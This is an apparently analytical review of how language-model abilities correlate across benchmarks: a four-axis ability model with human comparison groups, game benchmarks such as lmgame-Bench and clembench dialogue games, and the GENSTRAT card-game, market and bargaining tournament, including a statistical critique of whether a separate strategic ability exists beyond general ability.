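The final version of the four-axis model still has two solutions for the nine human groups. Four of the ten runs put the groups on average 2.71 units lower on the agentic axis and 1.58 higher on legacy question answering than the other six did. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The formula adds the abilities together, so for a benchmark that loads on both, a lower value on one and a higher value on the other can give nearly the same predicted score. The choice of solution changes how language models compare with people. In the majority solution, the best models of August 2026 had probably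 passed average people on fluid intelligence and were just reaching educated non-specialists on agentic work. In the minority solution, they were still behind average people on fluid intelligence and about to overtake every human group on agentic work.

This is unsurprising given the human data, which consist of 52 scores. The closest to an agentic result is a score of 72 percent on operating a desktop computer, from people who didn't know the software. The specialists' place on the agentic axis therefore depends largely on the rule that they can't be worse than non-specialists. The "top performer" group has only two scores, one on a set of mixed reasoning tasks and one on guessing where photographs were taken. Some labels also changed between the lab's two analyses. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90 percent on hard school mathematics, was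 labelled a top performer in the first and a domain expert in the second.

### Better predictions from several abilities

The lab compared the versions by how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. For every score in the table, it calculated the probability density that the model, fitted to the other scores, puts on the true value. It then added up the natural logarithms of these densities. A difference of 1 between two versions' totals means that one made the whole set of left-out scores about 2.7 times as likely as the other did. Only differences between totals are meaningful.

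| Version | Sets of axes among the runs | Total relative to the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four abilities, no ordering assumptions | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

The ± figures are standard errors, so the gap of 1,000 between one ability and four is about 30 times its standard error. The gain per score is still modest. In a hypothetical table of 4,000 scores, the four-ability version would on average put about 1.3 times as much density on each true value. Most of the gain comes before the fourth ability, since the three-ability version trails the final version by only 191. The human ordering doesn't improve prediction at all, while the assumption about model families improves it by a little over 100.

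The human scores can't account for much of the gap. To explain all of it, each of the 52 would have to be more than 100 million times as likely under the four-ability version, so the language models themselves must differ in more ways than one number can express.

Some of those ways are probably trivial. The lab's battery contains GPQA Diamond, its biology and chemistry subsets, and the same two subjects from the larger GPQA set that Diamond is drawn from. A version with an ability for science exams can predict a left-out score on one of these from the others, much as MMLU subjects predicted one another in Ilić's first analysis. Different effort settings of one model also produce nearly the same scores. Leaving out a whole benchmark, as Zhu did, or every score of a new model would be a harder test. The lab has suggested fitting the model to an older snapshot and checking its forecasts against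 later releases.

The gain is also compatible with a strong general factor, as in the invented six-benchmark example. The lab doesn't report the correlations between its four abilities, which would show how strong a general factor remains. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks suggests that it is strong. One number can therefore summarize a model well even when three or four numbers predict its next score better.

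### Where are the games?

The lab doesn't discuss BALROG, Chess Puzzles or EBR-bench in its account of the axes, and none of the benchmarks it names as defining an axis is a game that the model plays. Its human data contain no games either, although Epoch has scores from five chess players.

The lab's way of naming axes would also miss a game that draws equally on all four abilities, because such a benchmark lies equally far from every axis and defines none of them. BALROG could be such a case, since its weight on Epoch's general component was nearly as large as GPQA Diamond's. Long games plausibly load on the agentic axis, since Factorio and chess grouped with computer work and programming in the two earlier analyses of Epoch's data.

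No axis of strategic skill emerged, but the four-axis model was unlikely to produce one. If about six scores per language model fill 6 percent of the table, the table covers roughly 100 benchmarks. Epoch's list has four games, and a handful of games among 100 benchmarks would have little influence on the four axes. The lab doesn't report fitting a model with five or more axes, which could have given the games an axis of their own.

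Another obstacle is that the model is fitted to whole benchmarks, so BALROG's six games must share one set of loadings. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, fits the same kind of model, with several abilities, to individual questions and tasks. With that approach, each game could have its own loadings if enough models had played it.

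## Video games and dialogue games compared with standard benchmarks

Two 2025 studies scored games individually and compared them with standard benchmarks, whereas Epoch's index pools BALROG's six games. Each study had only eight models for the comparison.

### Six video games and a harness

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 models on six well-known games.

| Game | What the player does | Score |
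|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a cramped space, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable | Boxes on targets before the first deadlock |
| Tetris | Drops falling pieces to complete rows | Pieces dropped plus rows cleared |
| 2048 | Slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones | Logarithm of the merged total |
| Candy Crush | Swaps candies to line up matching ones | Candies removed in 50 moves |
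| Ace Attorney | Acts as a defence lawyer, questioning witnesses and presenting evidence | Progress through the trials |
| Super Mario Bros. | Runs and jumps through a level | Distance covered |

Most models play these games badly when they only get screenshots. Without help, 40 percent of the runs were no better than random play. So Hu and colleagues built a *harness*, software around the model with three modules that they can turn on or off:

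- **Perception** turns the screen into text. For the four grid games it reads the board from the game's own program and lists objects with coordinates, such as a box at (2,3). For Ace Attorney and Super Mario Bros., OpenAI's model o3 describes the pictures.
- **Memory** keeps the most recent states and moves, along with short reflections on what went wrong.
- **Reasoning** lets the model write out a long chain of thought before it moves.

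With the harness, 87 percent of runs beat random play. Perception helped most in Sokoban and memory in 2048. Even so, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never got a box onto a target in Sokoban, while o3 averaged eight. The harness also slightly confounds the comparison, because o3, one of the models tested, writes the reflections for every model.

### Which benchmarks each game follows

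The preprint *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) compares the games with 20 benchmarks of factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. It covers eight of the 13 models and uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Hu and colleagues left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores vary widely between runs. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 2,126 with a standard deviation of 1,778.

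They describe the results mostly in words. Sokoban correlates strongly with mathematics and coding, Tetris and 2048 with pattern puzzles, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test. The published game scores and benchmark ranks are enough to calculate the coefficients, after one repair. As printed, the rank table puts o3 last on many of the benchmarks and GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick first on most, which cannot be right. The ranks make sense if the columns follow the order in which the text lists the eight models. Ace Attorney's correlation with the language test then comes out at 0.98 instead of −0.67. These are the coefficients for five of the benchmarks, using scores with the harness:

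| Game | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (Aider) | Language (LiveBench) | Puzzles (EnigmaEval) | Word puzzles (NYT Connections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2048 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Candy Crush | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

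The pattern matches the verbal description, but every number in the table is high. The link with coding also depends on which coding test is used. The five games' correlations with BigCodeBench, where o3 and o4-mini rank seventh and eighth, range from −0.28 to 0.26.

Ace Attorney's link with language may partly reflect memorisation of the game's scripts, which are online. Models that could reproduce the scripts more closely played better. Hu and colleagues replaced the names, paraphrased the text and told models to reason from the evidence. They conclude that the effect of memorisation then disappeared, but the correlation between similarity to the script and game score was still 0.62. With only six models, the loss of statistical significance doesn't show that the effect had disappeared.

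### Four latent abilities

Hu and colleagues then looked for a few abilities behind the whole table by *low-rank factorisation*, a relative of principal component analysis. The table has eight rows, one per model, and 25 columns, for the 20 benchmarks and five games. The method approximates each entry as a sum of four products:

$$P_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{ik}\, b_{jk}.$$

Model $i$ gets four numbers $a_{ik}$, one for each latent ability, and benchmark $j$ gets four weights $b_{jk}$, most of them close to zero. Fitting adjusts both sets of numbers until the sums reproduce the table as closely as possible. The researchers then name each ability after the benchmarks with the largest weights on it.

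| Feature | Benchmarks with large weights | Games that draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language and broad knowledge | MMLU-Pro, MultiChallenge | Ace Attorney |
| 2. Coding | BigCodeBench, Aider | Candy Crush |
| 3. Symbolic reasoning and puzzles | EnigmaEval, NYT Connections | Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush |
| 4. Physical reasoning | PHYBench, EMMA | Sokoban |

Hu and colleagues warn that such a factorisation is not unique and that its features need not be interpretable. As with rotation in factor analysis, other sets of abilities reproduce the table equally well. Favouring sparse weights narrows the choice but works against a general factor, which loads on nearly every benchmark. So these four features, like the eight uncorrelated skills of Maimon and colleagues, are not evidence against a general factor.

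The data also only weakly constrain the features. The analysis fits 132 numbers (four abilities for each of eight models and four weights for each of 25 columns) to a table of 200 ranks. When Hu and colleagues added Super Mario Bros. and repeated the analysis, they described the third feature as puzzles and coding together, although coding had previously been a separate feature.

Their regression, which predicts a model's rank in a game from its ranks in five benchmark categories, gives the clearest sign of this looseness. It allows no negative weights. They ran it with two sets of categories, both including vision, mathematics and coding. One set adds language and physics, the other knowledge and puzzles.

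| Game | Largest weights with language and physics | Fit ($r$) | Largest weights with knowledge and puzzles | Fit ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.2 | 0.93 | Puzzles 2.4, mathematics 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Tetris | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.0 | 0.83 | Puzzles 6.6, vision 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 2048 | Mathematics 1.9, physics 0.3 | 0.25 | Puzzles 5.0 | 0.73 |
| Candy Crush | Physics 3.4, coding 2.5 | 0.86 | Puzzles 3.3, knowledge 2.2 | 0.91 |
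| Ace Attorney | Language 3.4, mathematics 2.4 | 0.85 | Puzzles 4.9, knowledge 1.6 | 0.85 |

When the benchmark categories include language and physics, each game seems to have its own mix of weights. When they include puzzles, puzzles get the largest weight in all five games, and the fit is as good or better. Ace Attorney looks like a language game in one version and a puzzle game in the other, with the same $r$. So the claim that each game draws on its own blend of skills depends a good deal on which categories the analyst includes.

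### How much eight models can show

With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to differ significantly from zero, and differences between high correlations are much harder to establish. If every true correlation in the table were 0.8, chance alone would produce estimates from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Nearly all the coefficients above lie in that range, so all the games may follow the same general ranking equally closely.

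The choice of models is a further problem. Five of the eight are reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) take the bottom three places in all five games and on 17 of the 20 benchmarks. If two tests both ranked these three below the reasoning models but ordered the models within each group at random, their expected rank correlation would be 0.71, almost the same as the average correlation of 0.72 between a game and a benchmark.

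So the general dimension in this table is mostly the difference between reasoning models and older ones. That difference is real and matters when choosing a model to play Tetris, but it is little evidence of how abilities correlate among models of the same kind.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same correlations for Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush. It comes from members of the same team and uses the same eight models, game scores and table of ranks, so it isn't a replication and adds no evidence about how the games relate to other benchmarks.

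### Training on one game

A training experiment in *LMGAME-BENCH* gives more direct evidence about what causes the correlations. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by trial and error on a simplified Sokoban and then tested it on other tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Before training | After training on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size | 11.3 | 24.2 |
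| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Stacking blocks, board shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Training on one game improved performance on another game and on planning, but not on mathematics or database queries. In a separate run, training on GSM8K improved mathematics but did little or nothing for the games. These results fit Thomson's sampling account better than a single general ability, because improving a general ability should have raised mathematics scores too.

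Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, though. The prompts asked the model to put its thoughts between special markers. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 37.9 percent on WebShop, about twice what the trained model scored with it. Hu, Huo and colleagues reply in their conference slides for *Lmgame Bench* that the trained model beat the untrained one in both formats on the grid version of block stacking, so format can't be the whole explanation. That seems right for block stacking (29.5 percent against 9.0 and 12.8), but it doesn't show that training improved WebShop performance beyond the effect of format. The experiment also covers only one small model and very simple versions of the games.

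### Dialogue games and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, studied games that consist of conversation. They tested eight open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Falcon families. All of them follow instructions fairly well, with more than 70 percent on IFEval, a test of exactly that. The games come from a collection called clembench:

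- **Taboo.** One player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it.
- **Wordle.** The player guesses a hidden word. One variant adds a clue, and another adds a critic who comments on each guess.
- **Reference game.** One player describes one of three grids so that the other can pick it out.
- **Image game.** This is another of clembench's dialogue games.
- **Private/Shared.** A customer gives details to a service agent, while a third party keeps asking the customer what the agent already knows.

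These games come closer to the definition of a strategic task than Tetris does, because most of them depend on what another player understands, although the players mostly cooperate.

For comparison, Momentè and colleagues used two question benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They also ran narrower tests modelled on cognitive assessments of people, covering working memory, switching between rules, planning, several kinds of reasoning, and social and emotional understanding. They measured agreement between tests with Kendall's $\tau$. Eight models form 28 pairs, so without ties $\tau$ is the number of pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by 28.

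| Cognitive test | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Private/Shared game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Understanding implied meaning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Theory of mind (what others know) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Switching between rules | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Social common sense | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

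Momentè and colleagues conclude that causal and logical reasoning correlate with both games and standard benchmarks, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlate significantly only with games. They call the link between games and social skills speculative.

The result for working memory is weak. Working memory has a significant correlation of 0.62 with Private/Shared and a nonsignificant correlation of 0.50 with MMLU. Reversing a single pair of models changes $\tau$ by 0.07, so the difference between the two correlations amounts to fewer than two reversals. The gap for emotional intelligence, between 0.98 and about 0.4, is much larger. That test asks a model to rate how strongly a character in a short dialogue feels each of four emotions, and it isn't obvious why this should predict how well the model keeps track of what a service agent knows. Since the study compares a dozen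 tests with seven benchmarks and games, a single high correlation could also be due to chance.

Surprisingly, planning is more closely related to the question benchmarks than to the games. The planning test has models schedule trips and meetings under constraints, and its correlations with the games are only 0.18 to 0.40 where Momentè and colleagues report them. A model's skill at planning a trip is therefore a weak predictor of how well it plays Taboo or Private/Shared. Instruction following is a better predictor, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 for every game in the analysis. Like AgentBench's card game, these games may partly measure whether a model keeps to the rules and the format at all.

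Momentè and colleagues also argue that games separate models better than question benchmarks do. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B score about the same on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard but differ widely on the image game, Private/Shared and two versions of Wordle. These large gaps make the games useful for choosing between the two models, but they don't show that the games measure a different ability, because correlations don't depend on how far apart the scores are. The study also compares scores as ratios, which make small differences look large when both scores are near zero, as they are in Wordle.

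### One cluster, a uniform loading, or neither

At face value, the two studies support neither a separate cluster of strategic tasks nor a uniform loading of those tasks on one factor. Ace Attorney scores group with language tests, Sokoban with mathematics and coding, and Private/Shared with a test of emotions.

The first study's data allow a more direct check of whether games form a cluster. Its five games have an average correlation of 0.82 with one another, compared with 0.72 between games and benchmarks and 0.70 among the benchmarks. In a bifactor model, these averages imply that games load about 0.85 on the general factor and 0.32 on a factor for games. The second loading is much smaller than the 0.55 in the invented six-benchmark example, and it falls to about 0.24 without BigCodeBench, the one benchmark that hardly correlates with the games. Model rankings are almost identical on Tetris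 and 2048 (a correlation of 0.98) but differ much more between Candy Crush and Ace Attorney (0.65).

Super Mario Bros. is the exception, and its rank correlation with Tetris is zero. This may be because it demands precise timing, which the other games don't, or because its scores are the noisiest, but three runs per model are too few to separate these explanations. Leaving it out was sensible for a study of correlations, but doing so removed the game most weakly related to the general ranking. Momentè and colleagues also excluded the image game and the standard Wordle from their correlations because the models scored too low.

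The second study doesn't allow this check, because it correlates games and question benchmarks with the cognitive tests but not with each other. Taboo and Wordle with a clue do have identical correlations with rule switching, planning, judging behaviour, social common sense and instruction following. This would happen if both games ranked the eight models in the same order, so it hints indirectly that some of the games group together.

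Neither study includes a player who gains when the model loses, so neither could detect a separate ability for bluffing, bargaining or predicting a rival's moves.

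## GENSTRAT: strength across generated card games, a market and bargaining

Unlike the video games and dialogue games, GENSTRAT gives the model an opponent who gains when it loses. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GenStrat*, wrote a program that generates two-player card games with betting, and had twelve language models play 50 of these games against one another. They published a first version in May 2026 and have since added newer models, other kinds of game and a comparison with a general leaderboard from November. A single ranking of the models holds up well across all the games, but it is harder to tell whether that ranking measures anything beyond general ability.

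### The games and their measured properties

Every game in the benchmark has two players, hidden cards and a fixed total of chips, a family that includes small versions of poker. The generator draws the deck, the hand sizes and the order of phases at random, and the phases can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at the opponent's cards. It then plays each game with random moves and rejects the game if it averages over ten moves per player or if the same seat wins more than 65 percent of untied deals. It also rejects games with a branch of the rules that can never apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. These games are very unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

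In one of the 50 games, each player antes 3 of their 10 chips and gets three cards from a deck of eight (the 10, jack, queen and king in two suits). The players bet in up to two rounds. Between the rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50 percent risk of paying a chip, and then both players draw another card. Later phases can add a simultaneous choice or a swap of cards. The higher total wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3, so a king is worth only 10 and a jack 11. A player relying on ordinary poker instincts would overvalue kings.

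Shadarevian and colleagues measured five properties of each game by simulating play between simple programs, without using any language model:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on what happens in the rest of the deal |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions depends on who the opponent is |
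| Information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action next to the best one |

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. Take one decision, and let $Q(a,c)$ be the number of chips by which the player ends up ahead after action $a$ in circumstances $c$, meaning the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later choices. The variance of $Q$ over actions and circumstances splits into three parts:

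$$V_{\text{total}} = V_a + V_c + V_{a\times c}.$$

$V_a$ is large if some actions are better on average, and $V_c$ is large if luck matters whatever the player does. $V_{a\times c}$ is large if the best action changes with the circumstances. Temporal contingency is the share $V_{a\times c}/V_{\text{total}}$, averaged over the decisions in a game. Suppose the unseen cards are equally likely to be good or bad. A bet gains 4 chips if they are good and loses 4 if they are bad, while a check gains nothing. Neither action is better on average, so $V_a$ is 0. The other two parts are 4 each, so the share is one half.

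The name "temporal contingency" is a little misleading, because a game can score high on it without any long-term planning. A one-move game of guessing the side of a hidden coin scores the maximum of 1. The property therefore mixes planning ahead with uncertainty about hidden cards.

Shadarevian and colleagues used an earlier, cheaper set of measurements to choose the 50 games, repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen. The benchmark therefore contains a higher share of unusual games than a random sample would, which makes it a harder test of whether one ranking holds across games.

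### From chips to strengths

Nine of the models played one another in April and May 2026. Three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, joined in September, but each met only three to five opponents, so their results are less certain. A match is a single deal. Each pair of models plays every deal twice with the seats swapped, which cancels any seat advantage. The complete tournament has 40,412 matches. The models read the rules, see a list of legal actions at each turn, and know nothing about the opponent's identity or earlier deals.

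Badly formatted answers distorted AgentBench's card game, but they had little effect in GENSTRAT, where the software replaced at most 0.33 percent of any model's moves with a fallback move.

The strength estimate works like a Bradley-Terry rating, but with chips in place of wins. In match $s$ between models $i$ and $j$, the margin $y_s$ is the number of chips that $i$ gains minus the number that $j$ gains, so winning 3 chips is a margin of 6. The model is

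$$y_s = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon_s, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_m = 0,$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the strength of model $m$ in chips per game and $\varepsilon_s$ is luck. GPT-6 Astra comes first at +0.72, with a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.94. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 0.1 of it, so their order is not settled. Llama 3.3 70B is last at −2.56, two chips below Qwen 3.5, the next weakest. These strengths imply that Astra should beat Llama by 3.28 chips per game, and the actual margin between them was 3.20.

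The ranking depends somewhat on counting chips rather than wins. A rating fitted to wins alone correlates with the chip-based rating at only 0.77, because some models win often by small amounts and others win less often but by more. The chip margin is the fairer measure because the prompts asked for as many chips as possible.

Strengths from a tournament are relative to the other players, so Shadarevian and colleagues also computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the games. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. The strongest models broke even against these strategies, while the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. In the 24 games where the researchers scored every decision, Astra chose an action with no expected loss 99 percent of the time. The ranking therefore also reflects how well the models play in absolute terms. The best models all play the easy games almost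 perfectly, so only harder games can separate them.

### How much depends on the game

Shadarevian and colleagues split the variation in the table of 12 models by 50 games into two parts. The main effect is how much the models' average strengths differ. The interaction is how far models depart from their own averages on particular games, which would be zero, apart from noise, if each model were equally strong at every game. Each cell of the table is based on few deals, so they estimated how much of each part was noise and subtracted it.

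| | Main effect | Interaction, raw | Interaction, noise removed | Ratio of interaction to main effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.54) |
| Without Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.65 (0.14 to 1.31) |

Two games share the main effect but have separate interactions, so each ratio implies a typical correlation of about $1/(1+\text{ratio})$ between models' true strengths on two games. This correlation is 0.75 with all the models and 0.61 without Llama, though the second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 0.43 to 0.88. Epoch found a similar median correlation, 0.73, between pairs of general benchmarks.

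Dropping Llama removes three-quarters of the main effect, although the order of the other eleven models hardly changes. One weak model can make a general factor look much stronger than it is among the models people would choose between.

The interaction also overstates how much the games differ in the skills they need. If every gap between models doubles on a hard game, strong models do better there than their average and weak ones do worse. This counts as interaction even though the models rank in the same order.

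Averaging over many games removes most of the interaction, so the overall ranking is stable. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted it on random sets of 12 games, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. With five games the median was 0.89, but about one set in twenty gave 0.68 or less. A study with five games, like lmgame-Bench's comparison with standard benchmarks, can therefore get a misleading ranking because of which games it chose.

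### A factor analysis without overall strength

GENSTRAT also includes a factor analysis, but it removes each model's overall strength beforehand, so its first factor is not a general factor in the sense of the earlier studies. It standardises each model across games, subtracting the model's average strength and dividing by its standard deviation. The earlier studies standardised each benchmark across models, which keeps the differences between strong and weak models.

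Suppose a strong model leads a weak one by 1 chip on an easy game and by 3 chips on a hard one. Their strengths are +0.5 and −0.5 on the easy game and +1.5 and −1.5 on the hard one. Subtracting each model's average leaves the strong model with −0.5 on the easy game and +0.5 on the hard one, and the weak model with the reverse. These numbers reflect only that the strong model's lead is larger on the hard game. If it led by 2 chips on both games, every number would be zero and there would be nothing to analyse, even though it was better at both.

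The first factor accounts for 38 percent of the remaining variance. To see whether chance could produce this much, Shadarevian and colleagues ran a parallel analysis with simulated noise in place of ordinary random numbers. With no common factor, the first factor exceeded 33 percent in one simulation in twenty. The second factor accounts for 16 percent, below the threshold of 18 percent, so they kept only the first. They also kept one factor when they excluded Llama and when they used only the nine April models.

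Strong models pull further ahead in games that score high on this factor. The games' scores on it correlate at 0.73 with temporal contingency and at 0.65 with state space. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest. But the strongest models' lead shrinks in games with high opponent dependence.

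Part of the widening comes from larger stakes. On the eight hardest games, ranked by a composite of the five properties, the spread in chips is 1.69 times the spread over all 50, but the ratio falls to 1.35 after adjusting for how much payoffs vary under random play in each game. Longer rules also play a part, since rulebook length correlates at 0.82 with state space. Controlling for length cuts Llama's loss per standard deviation of state space from 0.51 chips to 0.20, so some of its weakness is probably trouble with long instructions.

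The analysis therefore supports one pattern of widening gaps and gives no sign of a second, such as a group of models that gain on bluffing games whatever their overall strength. But the researchers say that with 50 games, the test could miss a weaker pattern.

Individual moves support the same conclusion. In 25,489 situations where two or more models received identical prompts, pairs of models with similar strength chose the same action more often than other pairs, but pairs from the same company did not. These results therefore show no obvious counterpart to Epoch's "Claudiness" component.

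### Games outside the benchmark

A ranking could be stable across the 50 games only because the same program generated them all, so Shadarevian and colleagues tested the ranking on new games that were progressively less like the originals.

GENSTRAT first used ten new games from the same generator and recorded each model's predicted strength before any match. Observed and predicted strengths correlated at 0.96 (interval 0.84 to 0.99). The second test used ten generated card games without betting, in which players draft cards, play them for their effects and score sets. Strengths in these games correlated with the original ranking at 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95). Each test had ten models and 440 matches.

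GENSTRAT then adds six games built outside the betting-game generator, with the analysis fixed before play. In the market and the negotiation, both players can gain at once.

| Game | What the players do | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives with cards, stealing and peeking, then accuse each other | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards from a shared market in which one rank is harmful | 0.66 |
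| Declare Race | Decide when to end a card game with a declaration that the opponent can challenge | 0.84 |
| Board game | Move pieces on a hexagonal board with hidden areas and secret goals | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete as sellers over repeated rounds, with lasting capacity and costly product redesigns | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract with four issues and private values | 0.82 |

The average over all six games correlates at 0.95 with the original ranking. It correlates more strongly than any single game because the parts of the scores specific to each game partly cancel. Each game has only 30 or 36 seat-swapped pairs, which is six or seven per model.

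A model's average also depends little on its strength in bargaining. The researchers put all games on the scale of their payoffs under random play. On that scale, strengths range from −2.58 to +2.16 in the market but only from −0.34 to +0.35 in bargaining. The market and the board game therefore largely determine the average, and the bargaining result has to be considered separately.

In the negotiation, a model's own earnings correlate at 0.82 with the 50-game ranking. The total value that the two sides create correlates at 0.54, which is not significantly different from zero with ten models. Stronger models seem to claim more of each deal, but there is less evidence that they make better deals for both sides. The five weaker models made all but one of the deals in which a side mistakenly accepted less than it would have got by walking away.

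This is the best evidence so far that models that are better at competitive card games also tend to be better at bargaining. It is also evidence against the idea that models win because they know poker. The strongest models' lead was larger in games less similar to two standard small poker games, but it was unrelated to similarity once the researchers controlled for the five properties.

### Holding general ability fixed

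One ranking could hold across all these games because some models are better at everything. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues compared the 50-game ranking with scores from the text leaderboard of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and found a correlation of 0.75 over eleven models. The table below shows the ranks of the ten models that also played the six new games. The middle column ranks them by the average of their published strengths.

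| Model | 50-game benchmark | Six new games, averaged | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Write $x$ for the 50-game ranking, $y$ for the ranking on the new games and $z$ for LMArena. The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ with $z$ held fixed is

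$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

For these ten models, $r_{xy}$ is 0.95, and $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are both 0.72. If the two sets of games shared only what LMArena measures, they would correlate at $0.72 \times 0.72 = 0.52$. The actual correlation is 0.43 higher. The denominator, 0.48, is the largest possible excess, so the partial correlation is $0.43/0.48 = 0.90$. The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

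The researchers had planned this test for the three new games that were complete at the time, and it gave 0.98 on those. They added the other three games afterwards.

Two models account for much of the result. Astra leads both sets of games but is fifth on LMArena, while Fable 5.1 leads LMArena and is fifth in both sets of games. Without these two, the same calculation gives a partial correlation of 0.69, which is not significant with eight models. This check is deliberately harsh because it removes the two models on which LMArena and the games differ most.

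### A strategic factor or a poor measure of general ability

The high partial correlation has two possible explanations. Strategic ability may exist separately from general ability, so that both sets of games measure it and LMArena does not. Or there may be only general ability, which the games measure well and LMArena measures badly. Both reproduce the three correlations exactly:

| Explanation | Loadings of both sets of games | Loading of LMArena |
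|---|---|---|
| Separate strategic factor | 0.72 on general ability, 0.66 on strategic ability | 1.00 on general ability |
| General ability only | 0.975 on general ability | 0.74 on general ability |

The problem is well known in psychology. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that when researchers control for a trait with an imperfect measure, some of that trait stays in the data and often looks like a separate one. The rate of such false findings can approach 100 percent when samples are large and the measure is moderately reliable, so testing more models would not solve the problem by itself.

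LMArena is an imperfect measure of general ability because its scores reflect which answers people like. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, found that writing style strongly affects the scores and that several models moved noticeably when it controlled for length and style. Shadarevian and colleagues used the scores with this control, which helps. But the five strongest models in the table are within 28 points of one another, so the top model would be expected to win only about 54 percent of votes against the fifth. Differences this small leave the order of the top models uncertain, which is why Arena now reports a range of possible ranks for each model.

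The order of these five models on LMArena is nearly the reverse of their order on the 50 games (rank correlation −0.90). The positive correlation over all ten models therefore comes mainly from the gap between the five strong models and the five weak ones.

An LMArena loading of 0.74 on general ability is also plausible. In the data of Maimon and colleagues, Arena ratings correlated at about 0.86 with the average over 44 tasks. If LMArena's loading were 0.86 and there were no separate strategic ability, the games would still have a partial correlation of 0.83 with each other, because they measure general ability much more precisely than LMArena does.

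The individual games give a hint in the other direction. If LMArena were only a noisier measure of the same ability, every new game should correlate less with LMArena than with the 50-game ranking, by roughly the same proportion. The published ranks give a more uneven pattern:

| New game | Correlation with the 50-game ranking | Correlation with LMArena | Partial correlation with the 50-game ranking, LMArena held fixed |
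|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Bargaining | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Market Salad | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
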